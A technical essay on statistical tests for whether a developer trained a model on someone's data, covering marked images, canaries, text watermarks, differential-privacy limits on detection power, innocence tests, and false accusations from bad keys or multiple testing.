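Knowing the category helped the owner much more than seeing the probabilities. After 20 passes, an owner who knew the category but saw only labels succeeded every time, while one who saw full probabilities but did not know the category almost always failed. A photographer of lighthouses can usually guess the category, although the developer might have labeled her picture "tower" or "coast".

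Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't defeat the test without ruining the model, but their early-stopping experiment probably overstates the loss in accuracy. They stopped training at pass 20, while their schedule first cuts the learning rate (the size of each training step) at pass 30. Accuracy usually improves after such a cut. A developer who planned a 20-pass run from the start could schedule the cuts earlier and might lose less accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether such a model would also escape detection.

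Other defences did little. The company could return the same answer to any two nearly identical queries, but the owner's random crops make the two versions look different enough to avoid this. Adding noise to the training pictures hid the marks only when the noise was strong enough to greatly reduce the model's accuracy. With labels only and the category unknown, the heaviest noise cut detection to six runs out of 20 but lowered accuracy to 62%.

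### Encoders, captions and language models

The same marked pictures also work against models that don't classify. Huang and colleagues trained image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features, without labels. An encoder tends to give more similar features to two altered copies of a picture if it was trained on that picture, so they used this similarity as the score. They detected the marks in 19 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and in all runs on the other two datasets. But this took far more queries, averaging about 456,000 on CIFAR-10 (3,560 pairs at 128 queries each).

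One experiment used OpenAI's released version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, fine-tuned on 25,000 captioned photographs, 2,500 of them marked. After one training pass, the test succeeded in all 20 runs with about 1,750 pairs. After three passes, about 300 pairs were enough.

For text, they had a language model write two paraphrases of each sentence and picked one to publish by coin toss. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's language model from 2023, on 10,000 short texts, including 1,000 of the chosen paraphrases. The score was the negative of the model's loss, so the data owner needs token probabilities. After one training pass, the test succeeded in all 20 runs on each of three datasets and needed between 287 and 389 pairs. After three passes, it needed about 12 pairs, one more than the minimum of 11, so the published paraphrase must have scored higher in almost every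 pair.

In both cases, the test flagged none of the models before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues couldn't afford to pre-train such models, but they expect the test to work for pre-training data too because large models memorise training data. However, a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens, with each text appearing once, may retain much less of each text than one fine-tuned on 10,000 texts.

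### A single picture

An owner with only one photograph can't use the two-version test, because one coin toss can't give a p-value below 1/2. By the rank lemma, she needs at least 20 versions to choose from to reach a p-value of 5%, and at least 100 to reach 1%. With those minimum numbers, the published version must outscore all the others.

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025), in *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, extend their approach to single items in classifiers, encoders and CLIP. They again combine a membership score with a sequential test with an adjustable false-positive limit. They also use the test to check two methods of approximate unlearning, which try to remove the influence of chosen items from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Neither method fully removed that influence from the classifiers or CLIP, even when it reduced the model's usefulness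 by about 10%.

### Canaries and copyright traps

A writer can vary her work in more ways than a photographer can, and she can also add new text. She can insert a random canary, like the news site's nine-digit identifier, or a copyright trap, which is a made-up sentence planted for the same purpose, much as mapmakers used to add nonexistent streets. A trap supports the same exact test if she draws it at random from a set of such sentences.

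Suppose the photographer has 40 blog posts ready to publish. If she hides the same random string in all of them, it appears 40 times in the training data of a model trained on the blog. She has made only one draw, but that is enough, because she can compare the string with as many alternatives as her query budget allows. If she gives each post its own string, she has 40 draws to combine, but each string appears only once. Repetition is usually better for the owner because language models memorise repeated text much more readily, though it also makes the string easier for a developer to find and delete.

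Canaries can also damage the text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* describes a 2024 scheme by Johnny Wei and colleagues that either inserts random characters throughout a collection or replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. People hardly notice the lookalikes, but language models read them as different tokens. When the researchers applied the lookalikes to MMLU, one Llama model's score fell from 52% to 41%. A benchmark maker can't accept such a change. Another scheme, from 2025, plants fictitious facts. If the photographer invented a shipwreck to catch a developer, she would mislead her readers.

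### Five rewordings of every question

STAMP, the test by Rastogi and colleagues, avoids such additions by rewording the text. A language model writes the public and private versions of each benchmark question, using the "green" and "red" token scheme with a different key for each version. For question i, the owner later computes

dᵢ = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions,

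and runs a t-test to check whether the average of the dᵢ is below zero.

For a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark, that average is close to zero across all the keys the owner could have drawn, but it need not be zero for the keys she did draw. If the public key happens to favour slightly more common words than the private ones, most public questions will be a little easier for any language model. A longer benchmark makes the t-test more likely to detect this shift, even though the shift isn't evidence of training.

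*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* measured this by drawing 1,000 sets of keys for each model that had not been trained on the benchmark, which gave the 15.8% false-positive rate on MMLU. That figure is for a version of STAMP that is less likely than the original to falsely accuse honest developers. The original also clips the most extreme 5% of the differences. For models not trained on the benchmark, clipping moved the average below zero by 0.37 to 0.73, toward an accusation. With clipping, the false-positive rate exceeded the nominal level for every model and dataset tested.

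The owner could correct this by making a separate random draw for each question. Suppose she has five rewordings of each of 1,000 questions and publishes one of the five at random. If a model was not trained on the published questions, the published version has a 1/5 chance of having the lowest perplexity of the five, so this should happen for about 200 questions. If it happens for 222 or more, she can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level without assuming anything about perplexity. A shared key may give the test more power, since all the public questions then favour the same tokens and training could reinforce the preference. Whether that would outweigh the loss of an exact p-value is untested.

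### Watermarks that pass into the model

STAMP needs perplexities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Two other methods look for the watermark in what the model writes. The radioactive watermark, which Tom Sander and colleagues introduced in 2024, rests on the finding that a model trained on text with extra green tokens begins to prefer green tokens itself. (The name comes from the radioactive image marks of Sablayrolles and colleagues.)

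In reading mode, the owner feeds the model her published text and checks whether its top prediction for each next token is green. The key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is green, so a model that wasn't trained on her text predicts a green token half the time. She skips repeated contexts because they would count the same random choice twice. For such a model, the number of green predictions is then binomial with probability 1/2. This mode requires the model's next-token predictions and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Generation mode requires only text that the model produces. The owner lets the model generate freely and scores a token only if the few tokens before it also occur in her published text.

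TRACE, from 2025, uses SynthID, Google DeepMind's text watermark. The owner gives the model the opening of each watermarked question, asks it to recall the rest, and looks for the watermark in the output. She scores only positions where many next words are plausible according to a separate language model, because a watermark can have little effect on the choice of a predictable word.

The dataset owner has to choose what share of positions to score, and this choice can affect the verdict. In one set of experiments with a Llama model trained on watermarked MMLU questions, the median p-value was 0.23 when the researchers scored 75% of the positions and 0.047 when they scored 25%. They tried five settings. An owner who tried all five on the suspect model and reported the smallest p-value could have a false-positive rate of up to 25% instead of 5%.

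### Random pairs of words

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* also proposes a watermark whose test needs only generated text and gives an exact p-value. The watermark makes certain words appear together more often. Suppose the photographer draws the pair "gulls" and "ladder" at random and edits her posts to use the two words together more often. A model trained on the posts may then do the same. A model that wasn't trained on them should not systematically favour this pair over the thousands of others she could have drawn.

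To build the key, the owner ranks the words in her dataset by how many items they appear in and keeps those ranked between 50 and 500. These words form about 100,000 pairs. She draws 250 pairs at random and keeps the list secret.

Next, a language model edits the dataset, aiming for the two words of each key pair to appear together in an item or not at all. When an item contains only one word of a pair, the model adds the missing word or removes the one that is there, provided the meaning stays the same. In one question about protecting animal habitats, it changed "activity" to "action by people on the planet" and "animals" to "wildlife". The experiments used three rounds of edits by GPT-5. In the first round, the model chose an average of about one addition and two removals per question.

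To test a model, the owner sends it the same short request for a question 20,000 times and collects the responses. For every candidate pair of words, whether or not it is in the key, she computes the correlation between the two words' appearances in the responses. She then subtracts the pair's correlation in her unedited dataset and calls the pair elevated if the difference is at least 0.03.

Let N be the number of candidate pairs, d the number in the key and K the number that are elevated. If X of the elevated pairs are in the key, the p-value is

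p = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, d − x) / C(N, d), summed over all x ≥ X,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls someone gets when drawing d balls from an urn without putting any back.

*Proof that the false-positive rate is at most α.* Fix the 20,000 outputs. They determine which pairs are elevated, and so K is a fixed number. If the outputs are independent of the key, then every set of d pairs is still equally likely to be the key. The number of elevated pairs in it therefore has exactly the hypergeometric distribution in the formula, and the probability that p is α or less is at most α. This holds for any set of outputs, so it also holds on average over all the outputs that an honest model could produce. ∎

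Suppose there are ten candidate pairs, three of them in the key, and exactly those three are elevated. Only one of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible keys contains all three elevated pairs, so p = 1/120, or about 0.008. If a fourth pair outside the key were also elevated, four of the 120 keys would contain three elevated pairs, and p would be 1/30. With a key of 250 pairs, if 2% of all pairs were elevated, a model not trained on the dataset would have about five elevated pairs in the key. The probability of 12 or more would be about 0.5%.

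The proof doesn't require the outputs to be independent or the word pairs to be unrelated. It also allows the owner to choose a cutoff other than 0.03 after seeing the outputs, as long as she doesn't use the key to choose it. The fixed request is important, however, because if she prompted the model with her edited posts, even a model that wasn't trained on them might repeat their wording and reproduce the pairs in the key.

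### How well the word pairs worked

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Gemma models for three passes on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks, with five keys for each combination of model and benchmark. At the 5% level, the word pairs revealed the training in 58 of 60 runs, TRACE in 36, and the generation mode of the radioactive watermark in ten. Chance alone would produce about three. The reading mode often did better on the larger models, with median p-values below 10⁻⁷ on the larger Llama, but it needs the extra access.

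The comparison somewhat favours the word-pair method, which used GPT-5 for editing. The other methods need to control how the rewording model picks each token, which GPT-5's interface doesn't allow, so they used a small Llama model. The radioactive watermark was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might have left a clearer signal.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the marked questions from one benchmark with unmarked abstracts of research papers. The table shows the median p-value over five keys.

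| Model | Marked questions only | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The larger models retained the effect better. At 0.7%, their median p-values were still below 0.05, while those of the smaller models were not. Light edits to the marked text, such as deleting random words or swapping in synonyms, weakened the evidence but left the average p-value at 0.03 or below for the larger Llama.

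Editing a benchmark question can change its correct answer. According to a language model used as a judge, 96% of the marked MMLU questions still had the same best answer, so about 40 in 1,000 may have changed. The other two rewording schemes preserved the answer in only 82% and 84% of cases. A blogger can check each edit herself, but she may not want a language model to choose her words.

All these experiments used fine-tuning, and the researchers leave pre-training as an open problem. In a pre-training set with trillions of tokens, a thousand questions would be a far smaller share than the 0.7% at which the smaller models already showed no reliable trace. The models were also asked for a new question immediately after training on questions, whereas a commercial chatbot usually goes through further training before release. Its answers may then no longer resemble the owner's text closely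 enough to contain many of her words.

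## What a classifier's answers cannot show

A random mark limits the probability of accusing an honest developer, but the answers may not contain enough evidence to catch a dishonest one. Suppose the suspect model labels each picture either "lighthouse" or "no lighthouse". The photographer tests it with ten noise-image keys like those of Bouaziz and colleagues, each with a randomly drawn label. If the model wasn't trained on her dataset, it has a 50% chance of matching each key's label. The probability of nine or more matches is then 11/1,024, or 1.07%, so at a significance level of 1% she can accuse the developer only if all ten keys match.

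### Few categories, few keys

When a classifier with C categories returns only its top label, a model that was not trained on the dataset matches each key with probability 1/C. The table gives the number of matches needed for significance at the 1% level.

| Categories | Chance of matching one key | Matches needed with 10 keys | Matches needed with 50 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 34 |
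| 10 | 10% | 5 | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2 |

Suppose training on her pictures makes each key match 80% of the time, independently of the others. With ten keys, she would almost always catch a classifier with 1,000 categories, and she would catch one with ten categories 99% of the time. She would catch one with two categories only if all ten keys matched, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Using fifty keys would raise her chance of catching it to almost 99%.

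The extra keys add very few queries, since each key needs only one. Sending the same noise image again doesn't help, because a classifier normally gives the same answer. The main difficulty is that each key needs its own altered pictures. Bouaziz and colleagues divided their altered pictures evenly among the keys, which gave each key about 128 pictures from ImageNet. Fifty keys at that rate would take 6,400 pictures, which is 0.5% of ImageNet but 13% of CIFAR-10, and the photographer has only 1,000 pictures on her website. If she instead divides a fixed number of altered pictures among more keys, each key leaves a weaker trace.

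A tester who sees only the top label also misses traces that a longer list would reveal. In the main ImageNet experiment, an average of 8.75 of the ten key labels were among the classifier's top ten, but only one was the top label. One match in ten has a p-value of just under 1%, compared with about 10⁻¹⁷ for nine matches in the top-ten test. Even when the experimenters put copies of the noise images directly into the training data, about 13 per key, only 1.5 key labels came first on average, although all ten reached the top ten.

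A developer can therefore weaken the test by returning less information. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that companies that train models on personal data can reduce the risk of membership inference by returning only labels, but that this doesn't remove it.

### The most that any test can detect

A cleverer score can't always make up for weak evidence. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything the owner sees, including her key and all the answers, when the developer did not use her data. Let P₁ be the distribution when he did. Any test accuses the developer when what she sees falls in some set A, so its false-positive rate is P₀(A) and its power is P₁(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| over all possible sets. It follows that

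power ≤ α + TV.

If training on the photographer's pictures changes the distribution of the classifier's answers by a total variation distance of 0.04, no test at the 1% level can have power above 5%.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on power, and the best test may have much less. In the example with two categories and ten keys, TV is about 0.71, so the bound is 72%, but the test that requires ten matches has a power of 11%. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) calls the inequality a "rough constraint" and replaces it with a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-positive rate.

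An outsider who can't retrain a commercial classifier can't measure its TV, but the developer can limit her power with differential privacy. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one item and any set E of possible models,

Pr[model trained on one dataset is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on the other is in E] + δ.

Now let E be the set of models that the owner's test would accuse. If one dataset contains her picture and the other does not, the left side is the power and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

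power ≤ e^ε × α + δ.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that if training is ε-differentially private (δ = 0), a test of whether one record was in the training data has power at most e^ε α, where α is the test's false positive rate. With ε = 1 and α = 1%, the power is at most about 2.7%. This limit applies even if the tester has the model's weights. Every answer is computed from the model, so the limit doesn't depend on the number of queries or on whether the tester sees labels or probabilities.

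*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that, conversely, a training method is differentially private if every test must obey these limits on false alarms and missed detections for every such pair of datasets.

The limit on the test's power is useful to a developer only if ε is small enough for the chosen α. At α = 1%, the limit reaches 100% when ε is about 4.6, so it rules out nothing for larger ε. At α = one in a million, ε = 8 still limits the power to 0.3%. A loose privacy guarantee therefore hinders an owner who wants extremely strong evidence more than one who accepts α = 1%.

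### Many pictures at once

The photographer usually wants to test a collection rather than a single picture. If the developer used k of her pictures, someone could get from his dataset to one without them by removing one picture at a time. The privacy inequality applies at each of the k steps. A lemma quoted in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) combines the steps and gives

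power ≤ e^(kε) × α + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the first term grows by a factor of 2.7 with each extra picture, and the bound exceeds 100% at the fifth picture. To keep the bound at 2.7% for all 1,000 pictures together, the developer would need ε = 0.001 per picture.

Gaussian differential privacy gives a bound that grows more slowly. It has one parameter, μ, and guarantees that detecting one item is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that for k items μ becomes kμ. The highest possible power at the 1% level is then Φ(kμ − 2.33), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

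| Pictures used | Highest possible power, ε = 1 and δ = 0 | Highest possible power, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 55% | 37% |
| 5 | No limit | 57% |
| 10 | No limit | 99.6% |

Even if the guarantee sets no limit on the test's power, she may not succeed. According to the same paper, converting a guarantee for one record into one for a group generally gives a loose bound, which can allow more power than any dataset and training method could produce. When Huang and colleagues trained models privately, the coin-toss test often failed even though the developer had used thousands of marked pictures.

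A developer could also protect each photographer's whole collection as one unit, so that the 2.7% limit would cover all 1,000 pictures. The developer would need to know which pictures came from the same photographer, which is hard after a web crawl. The developer would also have to add far more noise, which would probably make the classifier less accurate.

### When the test finds nothing

A failure to reject the null hypothesis can mean that the developer didn't use the data, that the developer trained in a way that left little trace, or that the test was too small. Brännvall and colleagues argue that privacy tests should have a stated detection limit, as laboratory tests do. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 training records. One flag is expected by chance, so the test could easily miss a model that exposes several of those records.

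The photographer can calculate a detection limit for her coin-toss test. With 1,000 pairs and a 1% significance level, she accuses the developer if the published versions win at least 538 times. The test has 95% power if training raises the published versions' win rate to at least 56.3%. A result of 520 wins is some evidence against an effect that large, but she would often see a similar result if the developer had trained on every picture and this had raised the win rate only to 53%.

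Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, saw such failures when they ran the dataset inference test of Maini and colleagues on a small language model. They had trained the model on documents from five collections, but the test detected only two at the 5% level. One of the three misses had a p-value of 0.775, which someone might easily have mistaken for proof that the model had not been trained on that collection.

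### A test for innocence

To support a claim of innocence, a test has to take as its null hypothesis that the developer trained the model on the dataset, so that a small p-value is evidence that he didn't. Shetty and colleagues propose such a test for language models, called PRISM. It requires the suspect model's log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in the text, and a reference model that can't have been trained on the dataset, such as one whose training data ended before the dataset came out.

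The tester first makes a copy of the reference model and trains it on the dataset, while also teaching it to imitate the suspect's token probabilities. This copy approximates what the suspect would be like if its developer had used the dataset. All three models then score every document with Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that adjusts for how spread out the model's predictions are at each position. The tester ranks the documents by score under each model and computes

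Δ = rank correlation of suspect and reference − rank correlation of suspect and trained copy.

Language models that haven't seen a set of documents tend to agree on which ones are difficult, and training on the documents changes that ranking. A positive Δ means the suspect model ranks the documents more like the untrained reference. The null hypothesis is that Δ is zero or less. To get a p-value, the tester resamples the documents 10,000 times and counts how often Δ is zero or less.

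Shetty and colleagues used PRISM to test four Pythia models on eight datasets that none of them had been trained on. All 32 p-values were 0.0002 or lower, so PRISM correctly cleared every model of having been trained on each dataset. They then trained one Pythia model further on documents from all eight datasets. Its p-values ranged from 0.113 to 1, so PRISM did not wrongly clear it. When they tested the same model on documents held out from those eight sources, PRISM cleared it on seven and was inconclusive on the eighth.

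These results don't show how often PRISM would clear a developer who had trained on the dataset. Its null hypothesis concerns rank correlations, and a model trained on the dataset can still have a positive Δ. The trained model had one on five of the eight datasets. On scientific papers from arXiv, its correlation was 0.447 with the reference and 0.393 with the trained copy. With 500 papers, this difference could be due to chance. If it stayed the same with 2,000 papers, the p-value would be about 0.01, and PRISM would wrongly clear the model.

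The choice of reference matters too. With either of two smaller Pythia models as the reference, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model on three of four datasets. The researchers chose how strongly the copy should imitate the suspect partly to avoid false clearances. They made that choice using the same trained model they later evaluated. Even if the eight datasets counted as independent trials, finding no false clearances would be consistent with a false-clearance rate of up to 31%.

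PRISM assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it. It does not cover a developer who took a tenth of the photographer's blog, and it does not cover her image classifier. Differential privacy would also limit a test for innocence. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) states the guarantee with membership as the null hypothesis, and the inequality has the same form. If ε is 1 and the dispute is about one picture, a test that wrongly clears 1% of guilty developers can clear at most 2.7% of innocent ones.

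### A small share, or someone else's labels

A developer may use only some of the photographer's pictures, for example because he filters out small files. Suppose the published version wins 60% of the time for the pictures he used and 50% for the others. If he used all 1,000, she would expect 600 wins and almost certainly accuse him. If he used a tenth of them, she would expect 510, and her power at the 1% level would be about 4%. Using a share f of the pictures multiplies the average effect by f, so she needs about 1/f² times as many pairs for the same power, or 100,000 instead of 1,000 if he used a tenth. A very large training set may also lower the 60%, because the classifier may memorize less of each picture.

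He may also have trained only on his own photographs, labeled by another company's classifier that was trained on her pictures. The radioactive marks of Sablayrolles and colleagues were still detectable after this kind of copying. A rejection would therefore not show that this developer had her pictures or knew where the labels came from.

### Regenerated pictures

A developer can go further and train the classifier entirely on generated pictures instead of the originals. In *DIPBox*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on existing datasets and used the generated pictures as new training data. Classifiers trained on generated CIFAR-10 pictures kept 93% to 97% of the accuracy of one trained on the originals.

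They then tried six earlier methods on 13 datasets generated from CIFAR-10 and seven from FairFace, a collection of labelled faces. The methods included radioactive marks, dataset inference and the coin-toss test of Huang and colleagues. None of the methods detected any of the 20 datasets. The coin-toss test had done much better on less thorough disguises, detecting 33 of 40 datasets whose pictures had been blurred, compressed or otherwise altered, and 15 of 17 that mixed original pictures with others.

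DIPBox detected all 20 generated datasets by comparing samples of the two datasets, 1% of each in these experiments, rather than a classifier's answers. It passes both samples through 1,000 small neural networks with random weights and measures the distance between their average outputs. If that distance is below 0.9 times the distance to the nearest of several independently made datasets, DIPBox flags the suspect dataset as regenerated. It can also compare the answers of two classifiers, but that method missed many classifiers trained on generated pictures. A photographer who can only query the classifier has no sample of its training data, so she cannot use the dataset comparison.

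The guarantee against false positives is also weak. The null hypothesis is that the suspect dataset was "independently constructed". The comparison datasets serve as null models, and the experiments used only three for each task. Even if the suspect dataset is exchangeable with them, the false positive rate is bounded only at 25% for each distance measure, and DIPBox can flag a dataset on any of three measures. When Dong, Meng and colleagues treated each comparison dataset in turn as the suspect and used the other two to set the threshold, DIPBox wrongly flagged five of 12.

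The margin on CIFAR-10 was narrow. The nearest comparison dataset, drawn from ImageNet, had a distance of 1.65, which put the threshold at 1.49, and some generated datasets had distances as high as 1.47. The researchers also deliberately left out datasets that came from the same distribution as the owner's but were not copied from it, reasoning that a developer with such data would not need to copy hers. But that developer is the one most at risk of a false accusation. If he licensed pictures of the photographer's coast from a stock agency, his dataset might be closer to hers than a generated imitation would be.

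A positive result from DIPBox therefore supports the claim that the suspect dataset is more like the owner's than a few chosen alternatives are. Showing that the resemblance comes from copying takes further evidence, and Dong, Meng and colleagues describe the result as technical evidence, not standalone proof. Rejecting the null hypothesis in a test with a random key would support the stronger claim that something derived from the published pictures reached the model. But that test works only if the key survives regeneration, and in these experiments neither the radioactive marks nor the coin-toss marks did.

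Even when datasets contain exact copies of the same data, it can be unclear which copied from which. In a survey of public brain-scan datasets, the same researchers found one that shares many identical scans with other datasets and has a licence forbidding derivative works. Its owner uploaded it after the others, so it may have been assembled from their scans, although the overlap at first suggested that they had broken its licence.

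### No picture in the answers

A classifier's answer is also far too small to hold a recognisable copy of a picture. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about ten bits, while even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture takes up 24,576 bits before compression.

The statistical evidence can still be stronger than it is for copied text. A classifier that wasn't trained on the dataset has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ of matching nine of ten keys, far below the one in a billion calculated earlier for a long passage and a million prompts. But a judge would see ten squares of random noise and a list of labels such as "jellyfish". To be persuaded, she would have to accept the calculation and believe that the owner drew the labels at random before publishing. The matches also wouldn't show which pictures the developer used, because the classifier learns each key from about 128 altered pictures together.

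## From a p-value to an accusation

Suppose the photographer publishes 1,000 new pictures with coin-toss marks. A year later, the published versions win 540 of the 1,000 comparisons on a company's classifier. The p-value is about 0.6%, and 540 is above her cutoff of 538 for a significance level of 1%. Before she accuses the company in public, she has to consider how many other classifiers and scores she tried, and how likely it was before the test that the company had used her pictures. She also has to convince other people that she really tossed the coins.

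### One key, many models

The 1% limit is an average over all the coin tosses she could have made, but she tossed the coins only once and will use the same results against every classifier she tests. Suppose all honest classifiers are slightly more confident about the brighter version of a picture, and by luck she published the brighter version 540 times. She would then get about 540 wins against every honest classifier and falsely accuse the maker of every honest classifier she tested, though few owners would be this unlucky.

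*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with another kind of key, the kind used for watermarking. Google and OpenAI watermark their models' text by using a secret key to favour some tokens over others. A false positive is an unwatermarked document that the detector flags. Most such schemes limit the average false-positive rate over random keys, but a company picks one key and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a company with a bad key has a rate of 10%.

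They drew 1,000 keys for each of several text and image watermarks and ran every key on thousands of unwatermarked items from public datasets. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, they called a key bad if its real rate on a dataset was above 1.5%. For each of the nine detectors with a theoretical cutoff, between 4% and 17% of keys were bad on its worst dataset, although the false-positive rate averaged over all keys never exceeded 1%. The 17% came from GaussMark, whose p-values are exact on average over keys.

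Bad keys arise because documents resemble one another. In several schemes, the key and the preceding token determine which tokens the watermark favours. The word "the" precedes a large share of English nouns, so a key that happens to favour common nouns after "the" raises the score of almost every document. Using the four preceding tokens instead of one eliminated the bad keys on ordinary web text, but some remained on computer code, which repeats long phrases.

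A company can also set the cutoff for its own key by running the detector on sample documents. This worked when the later documents came from the same collection as the samples. But cutoffs based on web pages raised the share of bad keys for the "green" and "red" token scheme on Python code from 7.5% to 23.8%. One detector for Google's SynthID, which has no theoretical cutoff, flagged an average of 34% of the unwatermarked code. The samples didn't match the documents under test, as can also happen with held-out text in dataset inference.

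Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold instead. Let α′ be the highest false-positive rate the owner will accept for her own key, and δ the highest probability she will accept of drawing a key worse than that. She chooses them so that α′ + δ ≤ α, and rejects the null hypothesis only if

p ≤ α′ × δ.

For α = 1%, she can set both to 0.5%, which gives a threshold of 0.0025%.

*Proof.* At this threshold, the false-positive rate of a random key is at most α′δ on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c with probability at most its average divided by c. The probability that the key's rate exceeds α′ is therefore at most α′δ/α′ = δ. ∎

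They also prove that no looser threshold gives this guarantee for every valid test. In their experiments, the stricter threshold left no bad keys in any of the nine detectors. It reduced power only slightly for most schemes on texts of 1,000 tokens, but GaussMark's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 89.4%.

The study didn't cover tests for training data, so applying it to the photographer's coin tosses is an inference. Its proof requires a p-value that is valid on average over keys for each fixed case. The rank lemma provides this for each fixed model, so honest models can take the place of unwatermarked documents. We can't infer how many dataset keys are bad from the rates for text watermarks. Classifiers trained on similar photographs could easily share tendencies, such as labelling all noise "jellyfish".

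With the stricter threshold, the photographer needs 565 wins instead of 538. With ten noise-image keys and top-ten answers from 1,000 categories, she needs four matches instead of two. Neither change matters much if the trace is strong. But if training raises the win rate to only 56.3%, the test's power falls from 95% to about 46%.

### Twenty suspects

Now suppose she tests 20 classifiers at a significance level of 5%. If all 20 developers are honest and the results are independent, the probability that she accuses at least one of them is

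1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If she then announces the one positive result without mentioning the other 19 tests, her readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so she accuses a developer only if the p-value is at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. The probability of at least one false accusation is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the results are not independent, for example because the same unlucky set of tosses affects all 20 classifiers.

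The correction only raises her cutoff from 527 wins to 545 with 1,000 pairs. It adds much more work to a test based on null models, which needs at least 399 of them to reach a p-value of 0.25%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which she doesn't know if she plans to test every new classifier for the next ten years. The α′δ threshold doesn't require that number, because it limits the share of honest developers that her key would lead her to accuse. But even with a good key, that share can be one in 200, so a long enough series of tests will probably still produce a false accusation.

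She can have the same problem with a single suspect. Suppose she can score a picture in four ways and count any of five sets of pictures, such as all of them or only the lighthouses, which gives her 20 possible tests. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 5% would be 64%. Their results overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far more than 5%. Running only one of the 20 doesn't help if she chose it after looking at the results, because with different results she would have chosen another.

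Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, follow a stricter procedure for watermarks in models that analyse graphs, such as molecules. Before testing any suspect model, the owner fixes the key, the method for reading the answers, and the cutoff of 94 matches out of 128. Li and Shen warn that anyone who searches over keys or cutoffs after seeing the suspect model needs additional error control.

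The photographer can get that control by applying the Bonferroni correction to all 20 combinations. Or she can use 200 pairs to find the best score and test it on the other 800, whose coin tosses played no part in her choice. She can also compare scores as much as she likes if she doesn't look at the tosses.

### How many accusations are right

Suppose the photographer tests 10,000 classifiers, and 1% of their developers used her pictures. If the test has a power of 90%, she correctly accuses 90 of those 100 developers. At a significance level of 1%, she also accuses 99 of the 9,900 who didn't use her pictures. Only 90 of her 189 accusations, or about 48%, are right, even though the test's error rates are exactly as stated.

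In general, if a share π of the suspects used the data, then

share of accusations that are right = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table assumes a power of 90% throughout and a false-positive rate equal to the level in the column heading.

| Suspects who used the data | Accusations that are right, FPR 1% | Accusations that are right, FPR 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 97% |
| 1% | 48% | 99.7% |
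| 10% | 91% | 99.97% |

An owner can improve her chances by testing companies she already has reason to suspect. EVOX says its car photographs are in the LAION datasets, so a company that admits to training on LAION is a much better suspect than one picked at random.

These figures are averages over all accusations, and a result that barely passes the cutoff is weaker evidence than the average one. It can even favour the developer. Suppose the photographer has trained her own classifiers on the marked pictures and found that the published version typically wins 60% of the time. If the company's classifier behaves the same way, she should expect about 600 wins. She gets 540, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level, but that result is about 66 times as likely under a win rate of 50% as under one of 60%.

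If training raises the win rate to only 53%, the same 540 wins are about 20 times as likely for a developer who used the pictures as for one who didn't. So she needs some idea of how large the effect of training should be before she interprets a borderline result.

### Forged evidence

So far, the photographer has been honest. A dishonest owner can get a perfect score on any classifier by sending it ten noise images, writing down the top label for each and presenting those labels as her secret key. All ten match, and with 1,000 categories the binomial formula gives a p-value of 10⁻³⁰. She can cheat the coin-toss test just as easily by querying the classifier first and then making "unpublished" versions that it scores lower than the published ones. Tests that use held-out data are open to cheating too.

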